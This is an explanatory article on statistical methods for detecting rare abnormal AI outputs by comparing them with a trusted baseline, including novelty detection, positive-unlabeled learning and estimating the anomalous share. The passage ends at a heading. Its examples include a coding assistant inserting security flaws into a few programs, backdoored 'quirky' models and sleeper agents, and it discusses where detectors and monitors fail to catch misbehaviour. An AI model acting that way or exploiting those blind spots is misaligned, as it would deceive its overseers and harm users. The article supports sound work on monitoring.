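# Finding a Small Share of Abnormal Outputs from an AI System by Comparison with a Baseline

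## The problem, the two samples and the basic terms

An AI system may behave normally in nearly all of its outputs and abnormally in a few. A coding assistant might write a security flaw into one program out of a thousand, or a company that sells access to a language model might answer some requests with a cheaper model. Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with finding such cases. It is usually called novelty detection when the search starts from a sample of normal data.

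Testing before release often misses rare behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give only safe answers in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 outputs, but it will appear about 10,000 times in a billion outputs.

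People usually have no labelled examples of the abnormal behaviour, because they don't know beforehand what form it will take. They may have a reference sample of outputs that they know or trust to be normal, perhaps from an earlier version of the system or from questions whose answers someone checked. They also have an unlabelled sample of the outputs they want to examine, which are mostly normal but may contain anomalies. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, gave this two-sample problem its standard mathematical form. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, illustrate it with handwritten digits. Their reference sample holds only 4s, their unlabelled sample holds 4s and some 9s, and the task is to find the 9s without any labelled examples of them.

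### The mixture model

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the unlabeled outputs follow the distribution

PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1.

P0 is the baseline distribution, the probability distribution of the system's outputs when it behaves normally. P1 is the distribution of the anomalies, and π is the anomalous share, a number between 0 and 1. Each output in the unlabeled sample is modeled as a draw from P1 with probability π and from P0 otherwise, with no record of which distribution it came from. The reference sample gives direct information about P0, and the unlabeled sample gives direct information about PX, the mixture of P0 and P1, but neither gives direct information about P1 or π.

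If a word appears in 1% of normal outputs and 21% of anomalous ones, and π is 1%, then it appears in 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 21% = 1.2% of the unlabeled outputs, which is 0.2 percentage points more than in normal outputs. All the methods rely on small surpluses like this.

The model places few restrictions on the anomalies, which may closely resemble normal outputs and need not be rare. The baseline assumption is stricter, because the normal part of the unlabeled sample must follow the same P0 as the reference sample. Any distribution shift between the two violates this condition.

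### Presence, share and identity

Someone with these two samples may want to know whether the unlabeled sample contains any anomalies, what share of it is anomalous, or which of its outputs are anomalous. These three questions require different methods and assumptions.

Asking whether any anomaly is present means asking whether π is above zero, or equivalently whether PX differs from P0. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, separate this question from the usual aim of identifying individual anomalies. They note that without example anomalies it becomes a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Such a test can give evidence of anomalies without showing which outputs are anomalous. In the word example, about 100 of 10,000 normal outputs would contain the word,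 give or take 10. In an unlabeled sample of that size, about 120 do. The surplus is some evidence of anomalies, but 99 of those 120 outputs are normal.

Estimating the share does not require identifying individual abnormal outputs either. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated, without classifying individual reviews, that a language model had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at four AI conferences. They measured how often each adjective occurs in human-written and in AI-generated sentences, used these frequencies to calculate each sentence's probability under both distributions, and chose the share that made the whole collection most probable. *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026) uses a version of this method to score each abstract separately.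 Liang and colleagues had samples from P1 because they could generate as many AI reviews as they liked, but people looking for unknown misbehaviour have no such samples. Without them, the share is not uniquely determined unless one assumes irreducibility, meaning that P1 does not itself contain a portion of P0.

Finding the anomalous outputs means scoring each output and flagging those above some threshold. This doesn't require an estimate of π, but it works only if individual anomalies look different from most normal outputs, or at least cluster where normal outputs are relatively rare.

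### What to compare

Statistical methods compare features, which are numbers or symbols computed from each output. The choice of features determines which anomalies these methods can detect. If anomalous and normal outputs have the same distribution of features, the mixture is identical to P0, and the methods cannot detect the anomalies, however much data they use.

The obvious first choice is to compare the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the model Meta published. They compared pairs of answers position by position and counted the matching tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model writes. They also explain that a coarse feature can hide differences between models. If the test uses only whether each answer is correct, two quite different models that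 are both right 70% of the time will seem identical.

Token probabilities carry more information than the text. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities. This detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned log probabilities. The method also detects only changes that affect the answer to "x", so it would miss a model whose weights stay the same and which misbehaves on a few particular prompts.

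A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning but not its wording. A separate model computes it, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, prefer embeddings because "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" are the same advice, though a model may give the two sentences different probabilities. The test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores, so it would miss a signal hidden in a model's phrasing. Rauba and colleagues warn that a result of "no difference" does not mean that the two distributions are the same.

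Using a judging model narrows the comparison further, to the property being scored. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave each output a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and compared only the scores. This is sensible if the concern is toxicity, but it would miss a model that had started to lie without any change in its toxicity scores.

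People with access to the model's weights can also use its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when another appeared. Their detectors could often distinguish the two modes even on questions where both gave the same answer, so the answers alone could not have shown which mode was active.

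Using every available feature can make anomalies harder to detect. In *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, Hoshen (2023) gives the example of bird pictures in which the anomalous birds have very long beaks. A detector has to measure beak length to find them, but nobody knows this in advance. If it also measures plumage, pose, background and a hundred other attributes, ordinary variation in those obscures the difference in beak length. In a simplified Gaussian model, the gap between the fraction of anomalies caught and the fraction of normal items wrongly flagged shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes, so going from one attribute to a hundred cuts the gap to about a tenth.

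### Baseline-only detection and learning from the unlabeled sample

Baseline-only detection uses the reference sample to describe normal behaviour and flags whatever is improbable under that description. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a Gaussian distribution, the multi-dimensional bell curve, to features of trusted answers. It scored each new answer by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre measured against the spread of the trusted data in each direction. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used a simpler variant, which averages the embeddings of safe answers and flags any answer unusually far from that average. It set the cut-off by maximising the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that requires labelled anomalies, so the method was not entirely baseline-only.

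An improbable output is not the same as an anomalous one. Blanchard and colleagues show that flagging low-probability outputs is the best rule if the anomalies are spread evenly over the region that normal outputs occupy, but there is rarely any reason to expect that they are. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that probability density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another loses no information, but it changes which points have low density. For any continuous distribution (under mild conditions), some change of coordinates gives every point the same density. So even someone who knew P0 perfectly would get a different list of anomalies if they used a different but equivalent description of the data.

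In semi-supervised novelty detection, the analyst uses both samples to train a classifier to tell reference outputs from unlabeled ones. Normal outputs occur in both samples, so the classifier can't reliably tell which sample they came from. Anomalies occur only in the unlabeled sample, so the outputs the classifier scores as most likely to be unlabeled are the most likely anomalies. The classifier effectively estimates the ratio of two densities, PX to P0, which a change of coordinates doesn't affect because it rescales both by the same factor. A single anomaly among normal outputs looks ordinary, but the method can detect many in the same region because they make the unlabeled sample denser there than expected from the baseline. Marandon and colleagues point out that scores built from normal data alone cannot capture the pattern of the anomalies. Blanchard and colleagues proved that with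 enough data the classifier approaches the best possible detector, whatever the anomalies look like.

Training the classifier requires first collecting an unlabeled batch with enough anomalies to learn from. If the batch contains none, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues call detectors that use only trusted data "online" and those that also use unlabeled data "offline". They consider the online setting harder and higher-stakes because the aim is to catch abnormal behaviour the first time it happens.

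### Positive-unlabeled learning and its vocabulary

Machine-learning researchers also study the two-sample problem as positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) defines this as learning to separate two classes from labelled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. Medical records are a typical case. They list people diagnosed with diabetes, but many people without a diagnosis also have it.

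"Positive" in this literature means the class that has labels. In the search for abnormal AI outputs, that class is normal behaviour, so "positive" means normal and "negative" means anomalous, the reverse of medical testing, where a positive result suggests disease. Bekker and Davis write α for the share of positives, so an anomalous share of 1% corresponds to α = 0.99. Blanchard and colleagues, however, remark that they tend to think of normal examples as the negative ones, and a "false positive" in anomaly detection is still a normal output that the detector wrongly flags. "Semi-supervised" can also mislead. In *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021), for instance, it refers to training on normal data alone, which is baseline-only detection.

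PU data also come in two forms. In what Bekker and Davis call the case-control scenario, the labeled and unlabeled examples are separate samples, as they are here. In the single-training-set scenario, someone labels part of one pool and the rest is the unlabeled data. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) is about the difference between the two, which can greatly affect the anomalous share of the unlabeled data. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are anomalous, and reviewers confirm 5,000 normal ones and set them aside, the anomalous share of the remainder rises from 1% to 2%.

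Most PU methods assume that the labeled positives are a random sample of all positives, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard assumption. For AI outputs, this means the reference sample must be typical of the normal outputs in the unlabeled sample. For example, trusted answers to easy questions poorly represent normal answers to hard questions.

### Measuring how well a detector works

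Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of the anomalies but wrongly flags 5% of the normal outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the fraction of normal outputs that the detector flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flagged outputs that are normal, here about 495 out of 575, or 86%. The two rates differ so much because normal outputs outnumber anomalies by 99 to 1. If the anomalous share were 10%, the same detector would catch 800 anomalies and flag 450 normal outputs, and its false discovery rate would be 36%. To reach a false discovery rate of 50% at a share of 1%, while still catching 80 anomalies, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

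AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate anomalies from normal outputs, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.96, even though 86% of its flags are wrong. AUROC can be high when most flags are wrong because it does not depend on how rare the anomalies are.

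Power is the probability that a test for whether there are any anomalies at all detects them when they exist. The same detector can serve as such a test if the analyst counts its flags. With no anomalies, 10,000 outputs would produce about 500 flags, and the count would exceed roughly 536 by chance only one time in twenty. With 1% anomalies, the expected count is 575, and the actual count exceeds 536 about 96% of the time. The test therefore has a power of about 96%, even though most of the flags are false. With only 1,000 outputs, the power falls below a third.

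## Mathematical results on ranking outputs without labelled anomalies

The baseline distribution P0 has density h0(x) at an output x, and the anomaly distribution P1 has density h1(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the outputs with the largest ratio h1(x)/h0(x) catches at least as many anomalies as any other rule with the same false positive rate. Computing this ratio requires some knowledge of P1. The central result of Blanchard and colleagues is that a different ratio puts the outputs in the same order and can be estimated from the reference sample and the unlabeled sample alone.

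### The reduction to classification

Let hX be the density of the unlabeled outputs. The mixture model gives hX = (1 − π)h0 + πh1, and dividing by h0 gives

hX(x)/h0(x) = (1 − π) + π × h1(x)/h0(x).

The right-hand side is a straight line in h1/h0 with slope π, so if π is above zero, an output with a higher h1/h0 also has a higher hX/h0. The word in the earlier example is 21 times as common in anomalies as in normal outputs. At an anomalous share of 1%, its ratio hX/h0 is 0.99 + 0.01 × 21 = 1.2, while a word that is only five times as common in anomalies has a ratio of 1.04. At a share of 10%, the two ratios would be 3.0 and 1.4, in the same order. The analyst can therefore rank outputs without knowing π.

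A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart estimates this ratio indirectly. If the samples are the same size, the ideal classifier assigns each output a probability hX/(hX + h0) of coming from the unlabeled sample, which rises with hX/h0. For the two words at a share of 1%, the probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.51. Both are close to one half, but only their order matters. The analyst doesn't need π to set a threshold either, because they can choose, for example, the score that only 5% of the reference outputs exceed. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that a learner can also maximise AUROC without knowing how contaminated the data are.

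In particle physics, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, proved a more general version independently, in which both samples may contain anomalies. If the reference sample has an anomalous share f, and L stands for h1/h0, the ratio of the two sample densities becomes

(πL + 1 − π) / (fL + 1 − f).

This still rises with L whenever π is larger than f. A few unnoticed anomalies in the trusted sample therefore don't change the ideal ranking, as long as they are the same kind as those in the unlabeled sample. But they weaken the signal. With f at 0.5% and π at 1%, the first word's ratio drops from 1.2 to 1.09. They also distort the threshold, because the trusted sample can no longer be used to measure how often the detector flags purely normal outputs. Metodiev and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with two small extra samples with known shares of anomalies.

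They stress that the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. In their simulation with two bell curves, a classifier trained on mixtures matched one trained on labelled examples only when the training sets were large enough and the mixtures differed enough in composition. Two samples with 0% and 1% abnormal outputs differ very little in composition.

### Baseline-only detection as a special case

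Let h0 be the density of normal outputs and h1 the density of anomalies. Baseline-only detection ranks outputs by 1/h0(x). This gives the same order as h1(x)/h0(x) if h1 is constant over the region where normal outputs lie, so the method suits evenly spread anomalies. Blanchard and colleagues observe that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes such an even spread, and that the resulting detectors can perform arbitrarily badly when the anomalies overlap with normal outputs and are far from evenly spread.

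Suppose a coding assistant writes mostly Python, some JavaScript and a little Rust. Anomalous programs make up 1% of its output, and all of them are in JavaScript. The only feature is the programming language.

| Language | Normal outputs | Anomalies | Unlabeled sample | hX/h0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 70% | 0% | 69.30% | 0.990 |
| JavaScript | 29% | 100% | 29.71% | 1.024 |
| Rust | 1% | 0% | 0.99% | 0.990 |

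Baseline-only detection flags the Rust programs first because they are rarest, but finds no anomalies among them. An ideal classifier that compares the samples ranks the JavaScript programs first because there are slightly more of them than the baseline would predict, even though no single one looks unusual.

Detecting the surplus of JavaScript programs takes a lot of data. With 10,000 programs in each sample, the unlabeled sample has on average 71 more JavaScript programs than the reference sample, but the difference varies by about 64 by chance. With a million in each, the surplus is 7,100 and the chance variation is about 640. Even with the larger samples, only about one in 30 of the JavaScript programs is anomalous. The theorem guarantees the best ranking that the chosen features allow, which may still be poor.

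### The price of rarity

A classifier trained on finite data falls short of the ideal. To measure how much this matters, Blanchard and colleagues define a surrogate problem, which is to flag as many unlabeled outputs as possible while flagging no more than a set fraction of normal ones. The unflagged outputs consist of missed anomalies and of normal outputs that the detector rightly leaves alone. If the miss rate is the fraction of anomalies that the detector fails to flag, then

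unflagged share of the unlabeled outputs = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate).

Suppose a classifier has the permitted false positive rate but leaves 0.5 percentage points more of the unlabeled outputs unflagged than the best classifier would. All of those extra unflagged outputs are missed anomalies. If anomalies make up 1% of the outputs, half a percentage point is half of them, so the miss rate is 50 percentage points higher than it could be. The general bound is

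excess miss rate ≤ (1/π) × [shortfall in the surrogate problem + (1 − π)ε],

where ε is the amount by which the false positive rate exceeds its limit. The term in ε is there because extra false flags can make up the numbers when the detector misses anomalies. At a share of 1%, exceeding the limit by 0.1 percentage points can conceal nearly 10 percentage points of additional misses.

The bound on the excess miss rate depends on the amount of data and on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. With VC dimension V, n outputs in each sample and a share π of abnormal outputs, the bound is roughly proportional to (1/π)√(V/n). If π falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular classifier may do better.

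In the bound for precision, the fraction of flagged outputs that are anomalous, the factor 1/π is replaced by one divided by the fraction of outputs that the best detector flags. If that detector flags 5% of normal outputs, this factor is at most about 20, however rare the anomalies are. A trained detector can therefore approach the best possible precision without an enormous sample, but the best possible precision may be low. In the earlier example, precision was only 14%.

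### The hybrid method

The reduction fails when π is zero, because hX/h0 then equals 1 everywhere. A detector trained on such a batch would be useless for finding anomalies in later outputs. Baseline-only detection would still flag improbable outputs.

Blanchard and colleagues propose a hybrid of the two approaches. The analyst adds a small proportion p of artificial points to the unlabeled sample, spread evenly over a region that contains all normal outputs, and trains the classifier as before. If there are no real anomalies, the samples differ only in the artificial points, and the classifier learns to rank outputs by 1/h0, as baseline-only detection does. If real anomalies greatly outnumber the artificial points, the ranking depends mostly on the real anomalies.

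An analyst who doesn't know π can't be sure of choosing a good p. The bound multiplies training errors by 1/p when π is zero, so a larger p tightens it. But when π is above zero, the artificial points can add about p/π to the miss rate, so a larger p can cause more misses. With p at 0.1%, the bound multiplies training errors by 1,000 when there are no anomalies, and the artificial points can add about 10 percentage points to the miss rate when the anomalous share is 1%. Raising p to 1% reduces the multiplier to 100, but the bound then guarantees nothing about the miss rate at that share.

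Using artificial points also means assuming again that anomalies are evenly spread, and evenness, like low density, depends on the choice of coordinates. Blanchard and colleagues note that any other prior guess about the anomalies can replace the even spread. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise adds synthetic anomalies to the training data, to cover regions where real data are sparse, and proves that neural network classifiers trained this way converge to the optimum. Its method also uses some known anomalies.

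### The random-draw assumption in PU learning

Researchers in PU learning reached a similar result about ranking by a different route. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled examples are "selected completely at random" from their class. With normal behaviour as the labelled class, this means that every normal output has the same probability c of receiving a label, whatever it looks like. Since anomalies never receive one,

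P(labelled | x) = c × P(normal | x).

A classifier that predicts which outputs have labels therefore gives probabilities that are wrong only by the constant factor c, which does not affect the ranking. Elkan and Noto recover the actual probabilities by dividing by c, which they estimate as the classifier's average score on labelled examples held out from training. This works if those examples clearly belong to their class. In a simulation with 20 such examples, the estimate was 0.193 and the true value was 0.2. They then use the probabilities to train a second classifier, counting each unlabelled example partly as a member of each class.

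Blanchard and colleagues object that the estimate of c requires the single-training-set scenario, which many applications don't fit. If people collect the reference sample separately, its size relative to the unlabeled sample reflects only how much data they happened to collect. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the false positive rate instead of estimating probabilities.

Assuming that the reference sample is a random draw from normal answers is a strong assumption. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that people may label the examples that are easiest to obtain or most obviously belong to the class. Suppose half of all normal answers are long, and reviewers are twice as likely to confirm a short answer as a long one. Long answers then make up a third of the reference sample but about half of the unlabelled sample, a ratio of 1.5. The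 word that is 21 times as common in anomalies has a ratio of only 1.2, so a detector would rank ordinary long answers as more suspicious than answers containing the word. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* says the usual remedies are to estimate each example's probability of being labelled or to make restrictive assumptions about how people choose what to label.

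### Estimating errors by subtraction

Many PU methods train a classifier to minimise its risk, which is its average loss over all outputs. The loss measures how bad an answer is, and in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk has a normal part and an anomaly part:

R = (1 − π)N0 + πA1.

The reference sample gives a direct estimate of N0, the average loss on normal outputs. It is harder to estimate A1, the average loss on anomalies, because nobody has labelled any. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe how earlier researchers obtained the anomaly part by subtraction. Let A0 and AX be the average losses on normal outputs and on unlabeled outputs if "anomalous" were the right answer for every one of them. Because the unlabeled outputs are a mixture,

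AX = (1 − π)A0 + πA1, and therefore πA1 = AX − (1 − π)A0.

The two samples supply estimates of both AX and A0. Substituting them gives

R = (1 − π)N0 + AX − (1 − π)A0,

an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. Unlike the ranking, it requires a value for π, which the analyst has to know or estimate separately.

When π is small, the subtraction leaves a tiny difference between two large numbers. The detector in the earlier example catches 80% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal outputs. It leaves 95% of normal outputs and 94.25% of unlabeled outputs unflagged, so the anomaly part is 0.9425 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.002, which is correct because the detector misses 20% of the anomalies and they make up 1% of the outputs. But with 10,000 outputs in each sample, chance makes the difference vary by about 0.003. Estimates of the miss rate then vary around the true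 20% by about 32 percentage points, and about one in four is negative.

A wrong value of π causes similar errors, which more data cannot correct. If the analyst believes the share is 2%, the same calculation gives a miss rate of 58%. If the analyst believes it is 0.5%, the calculation gives a negative miss rate, even with unlimited data.

Kiryo and colleagues give a general rate for the sampling error of the anomaly part. With n0 reference outputs and nX unlabelled ones, the error is of the order (1 − π)/√n0 + 1/√nX, where π is the share of anomalies. With n1 labelled anomalies, it would be π/√n1. If the two classes are equally common, large reference and unlabelled samples can give a smaller error than a few labelled anomalies. At a share of 1%, the formula implies that matching the error from 100 labelled anomalies takes about four million outputs in each sample.

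Training aggravates the problem because the learning algorithm searches for the classifier with the lowest estimated risk. A flexible neural network can memorise the reference outputs and classify them as normal with extreme confidence, which makes A0 very large. Because the estimate subtracts A0, it can then fall far below zero, although true risk is never negative. Kiryo and colleagues showed this using 100 labelled even handwritten digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits, about half of them odd. The estimated risk on the training data became negative, and the risk on new digits ended up higher than that of a network trained on only 150 labelled even and odd digits.

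Their correction replaces the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

R = (1 − π)N0 + max{0, AX − (1 − π)A0}.

During training, if the difference for a small batch of data drops below zero, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. In the digit experiment, this gave the lowest final risk of the three methods, and it removed the overfitting on four benchmark tasks with images, text and numerical data. The class without labels made up 50–60% of the data in those tasks, so they provide little evidence about shares near 1%.

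The non-negative estimate keeps training from driving the estimated error below zero, but it adds no information about the anomalies. For the detector above, it would set about a quarter of the estimates of the anomaly part to zero, as if the detector missed nothing. It is also too high on average, though this bias disappears as the samples grow.

Researchers still encounter the same instability. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data*, had labelled anomalies and obtained the normal part by subtraction. In their experiments the difference often fell towards negative infinity, so they trained on its absolute value. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on the non-negative estimate for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

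### How much data the guarantees require

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, studied how many examples a PU learner needs. Let d be the VC dimension of the available classifiers. Let ε now be the tolerated excess in overall error, where overall error is the fraction of all outputs that the classifier gets wrong. If one of the classifiers separates normal outputs from anomalies perfectly, about d/ε outputs in each sample are enough, and the learner doesn't need to know π. Of the classifiers that flag no reference outputs, it picks the one that flags the most unlabeled outputs. This method dates from 2002, and Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no learner can succeed with far fewer reference outputs. If no classifier is perfect but π is known, about d/ε² outputs are needed. They proved that this is nearly the minimum when half the outputs are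 anomalous.

Overall error is a lenient standard when anomalies are rare. If 1% of outputs are abnormal, a detector that flags nothing misclassifies only 1% of them, so ε has to be much smaller than 1% for the guarantee to be useful. For a linear classifier with 100 features and ε = 0.1%, d/ε is about 100,000 outputs per sample and d/ε² is about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

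If no classifier is perfect and the anomalous share π is unknown, no amount of data guarantees an error close to the best possible. In the proof, all outputs look identical, and either 1% or 99% of them are anomalous. The two samples are the same in both cases. The best detector flags nothing in the first case and everything in the second, so it is wrong 1% of the time. A learner given only the samples must make the same choice in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong 99% of the time. Mansouri and Ben-David also give a learner whose error is at most 99 times the best possible, apart from sampling error.

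This is compatible with the result of Blanchard and colleagues. The ranking of outputs by how suspicious they are doesn't depend on π, but the number to flag to make the fewest errors does. Fixing the false positive rate avoids having to work out that number.

Mansouri and Ben-David also consider reference samples that are not drawn at random. If a perfect classifier exists, and every relevant group of normal outputs appears in the reference sample with at least a fraction r of its proper frequency, the learner needs about d/(rε) reference outputs. For example, if reviewers confirm difficult answers at a tenth of the proper rate, the analyst needs ten times as many reference outputs. If the reference sample also includes kinds of output that never occur in the unlabeled sample, the required amount of data can grow exponentially with the number of features.

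The unlabeled sample can be unrepresentative too. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) analyse a learner whose unlabeled data come only partly from the distribution of interest, in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*. If a fraction σ of the data come from that distribution, and a perfect classifier exists, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/(εσ)². An analyst whose logs are half filled with another system's outputs would need about four times as many examples. Lee and colleagues show that choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors, the usual approach, fails in this setting, and they replace it with an iterative procedure.

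## Mathematical results on determining the anomalous share

An analyst can rank outputs by how suspicious they are without knowing the anomalous share π, but needs π to work out how often the system misbehaves or what fraction of the flags are correct. Even with unlimited data, the two samples do not determine π, so every estimate depends on an assumption about the anomalies.

### Why the share is ambiguous

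Suppose the analyst has so much data that they know P0 and PX exactly. Blanchard and colleagues show that many values of π still fit. If PX = (1 − π)P0 + πP1, then for any γ between 0 and 1 − π it is also true that

PX = (1 − π − γ)P0 + (π + γ)P1′, where P1′ = (πP1 + γP0)/(π + γ).

The new equation moves some normal-looking behaviour from the normal part to the anomalous part without changing the outputs. A system that misbehaves in 2% of its outputs therefore produces the same data as one that misbehaves in 10% of them, if four-fifths of the second system's misbehaviour looks exactly like normal behaviour. In the extreme case, every output is anomalous and P1 equals PX.

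*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) proves that without restrictions on the unknown distribution, every mixture is consistent with an interval of shares. For the anomalous share, this interval always extends up to 100%. Only its lower end depends on the data, so the convention is to report the lower end.

### The smallest share that explains the data

If the anomalous share is π, normal outputs alone contribute (1 − π)P0(S) to any set S of outputs. The unlabeled sample must contain at least that much of S, so 1 − π can't exceed PX(S)/P0(S). The set with the lowest ratio gives the tightest limit. The smallest share compatible with the data is therefore

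π* = 1 − min PX(S)/P0(S),

where the minimum is over all sets that have positive probability under P0. (Strictly, it is an infimum, because there may be no single lowest ratio.)

Suppose normal outputs fall into types A, B and C, and 2% of the unlabeled outputs are anomalous. The table compares the case where all the anomalies are type C with the case where half are type C and the other half have the same mix of types as normal outputs.

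| Type | Normal outputs | Unlabeled, all anomalies C | Ratio | Unlabeled, half the anomalies normal-looking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58.8% | 0.98 | 59.4% | 0.99 |
| B | 30% | 29.4% | 0.98 | 29.7% | 0.99 |
| C | 10% | 11.8% | 1.18 | 10.9% | 1.09 |

If all the anomalies are of type C, the lowest ratio is 0.98 and the formula returns 2%, which is correct. If half of them look normal, the lowest ratio is 0.99 and the formula returns only 1%. The formula uses the shortage of types A and B, which shows how much normal behaviour the anomalies have displaced. The surplus of type C would underestimate the share, since it is only 1.8 percentage points even when all the anomalies are of that type.

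Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give an equation that shows how much the formula misses. Converted to the anomalous share, it is

π* = π(1 − κ),

where κ is the largest portion of P0 that P1 contains, or equivalently the smallest ratio P1(S)/P0(S). In the example with normal-looking anomalies, κ is one half. But κ can be above zero even if every anomaly is plainly a fault. If the anomalies are 20% type A, 20% type B and 60% type C, type A is a third as common among them as among normal outputs. Then κ is one third, and a true share of 2% gives a π* of 1.3%. Since π* is never larger than π, it is always a valid lower limit.

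### Irreducibility and anchor sets

The formula is exact when κ is zero, which is the irreducibility assumption. For an AI system, this means that it must almost never produce some kinds of normal output when it misbehaves. More exactly, there must be groups of outputs in which anomalies are as rare as one likes compared with normal outputs. The anomalies may still look ordinary, as those of type C do.

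A coding assistant that inserts security flaws only into login code satisfies irreducibility, because all its other programs are normal. Suppose instead that it inserts a flaw into one program in 50 at random, and the features record only each program's subject and length. The flawed programs then have the same distribution of features as normal programs, and π* is zero. Adding a feature correlated with the flaws would raise π*, but for irreducibility to hold, some values of that feature would have to occur almost only in normal programs.

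*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) describes a stronger assumption, the anchor-set condition. It requires a set of outputs that contains no anomalies and at least a fraction γ of the normal outputs. When all the anomalies are of type C, types A and B together form an anchor set with γ = 90%. For the coding assistant, the anchor set is every program without login code.

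Irreducibility can hold without an anchor set. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the known distribution (normal outputs) is at least as wide as the unknown one (anomalies). Both curves cover the whole number line, but far out on one side the ratio of anomalies to normal outputs approaches zero. Irreducibility fails if the anomalies are more widely spread than the normal outputs. For example, if normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalous scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, κ is about 0.26, and the formula underestimates the true share by about a quarter.

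Some estimators need a stronger condition than the existence of an anchor set. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that Elkan and Noto's method, which averages a classifier's scores on labelled examples, is exact only if the two classes never overlap. If reviewers label part of a single pool with the A, B and C proportions above, and all the anomalies are of type C, the method returns about 0.3% instead of 2%, even with unlimited data.

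Zhu and colleagues describe real problems where irreducibility fails. In radiation detection, the labelled sample contains gamma rays from a known source such as caesium-137, and the unlabelled sample also contains background radiation. The background covers all the energies that the source emits, so no energy comes only from the source. In marketing, the labelled sample consists of past buyers, but no customer profile guarantees a purchase. An AI fault that can occur in any kind of answer raises the same difficulty, because no kind of answer is certain to be normal.

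Their remedy is to use some information about which outputs are normal in one part of the data. If s is the fraction of unlabeled type A outputs that are normal, then

1 − π = s × PX(A)/P0(A).

In the example with normal-looking anomalies, s is 98.99%. Multiplying it by 0.99 gives 0.98, which leaves an anomalous share of 2%, the true value. Reviewers would need to check only type A outputs, but they would have to recognise the anomalies among them. If they noticed only half, the estimate would be 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues prove that when s is overestimated in this way, the estimate is still a lower limit on the true share and is never worse than the one from the original formula.

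### A lower confidence bound

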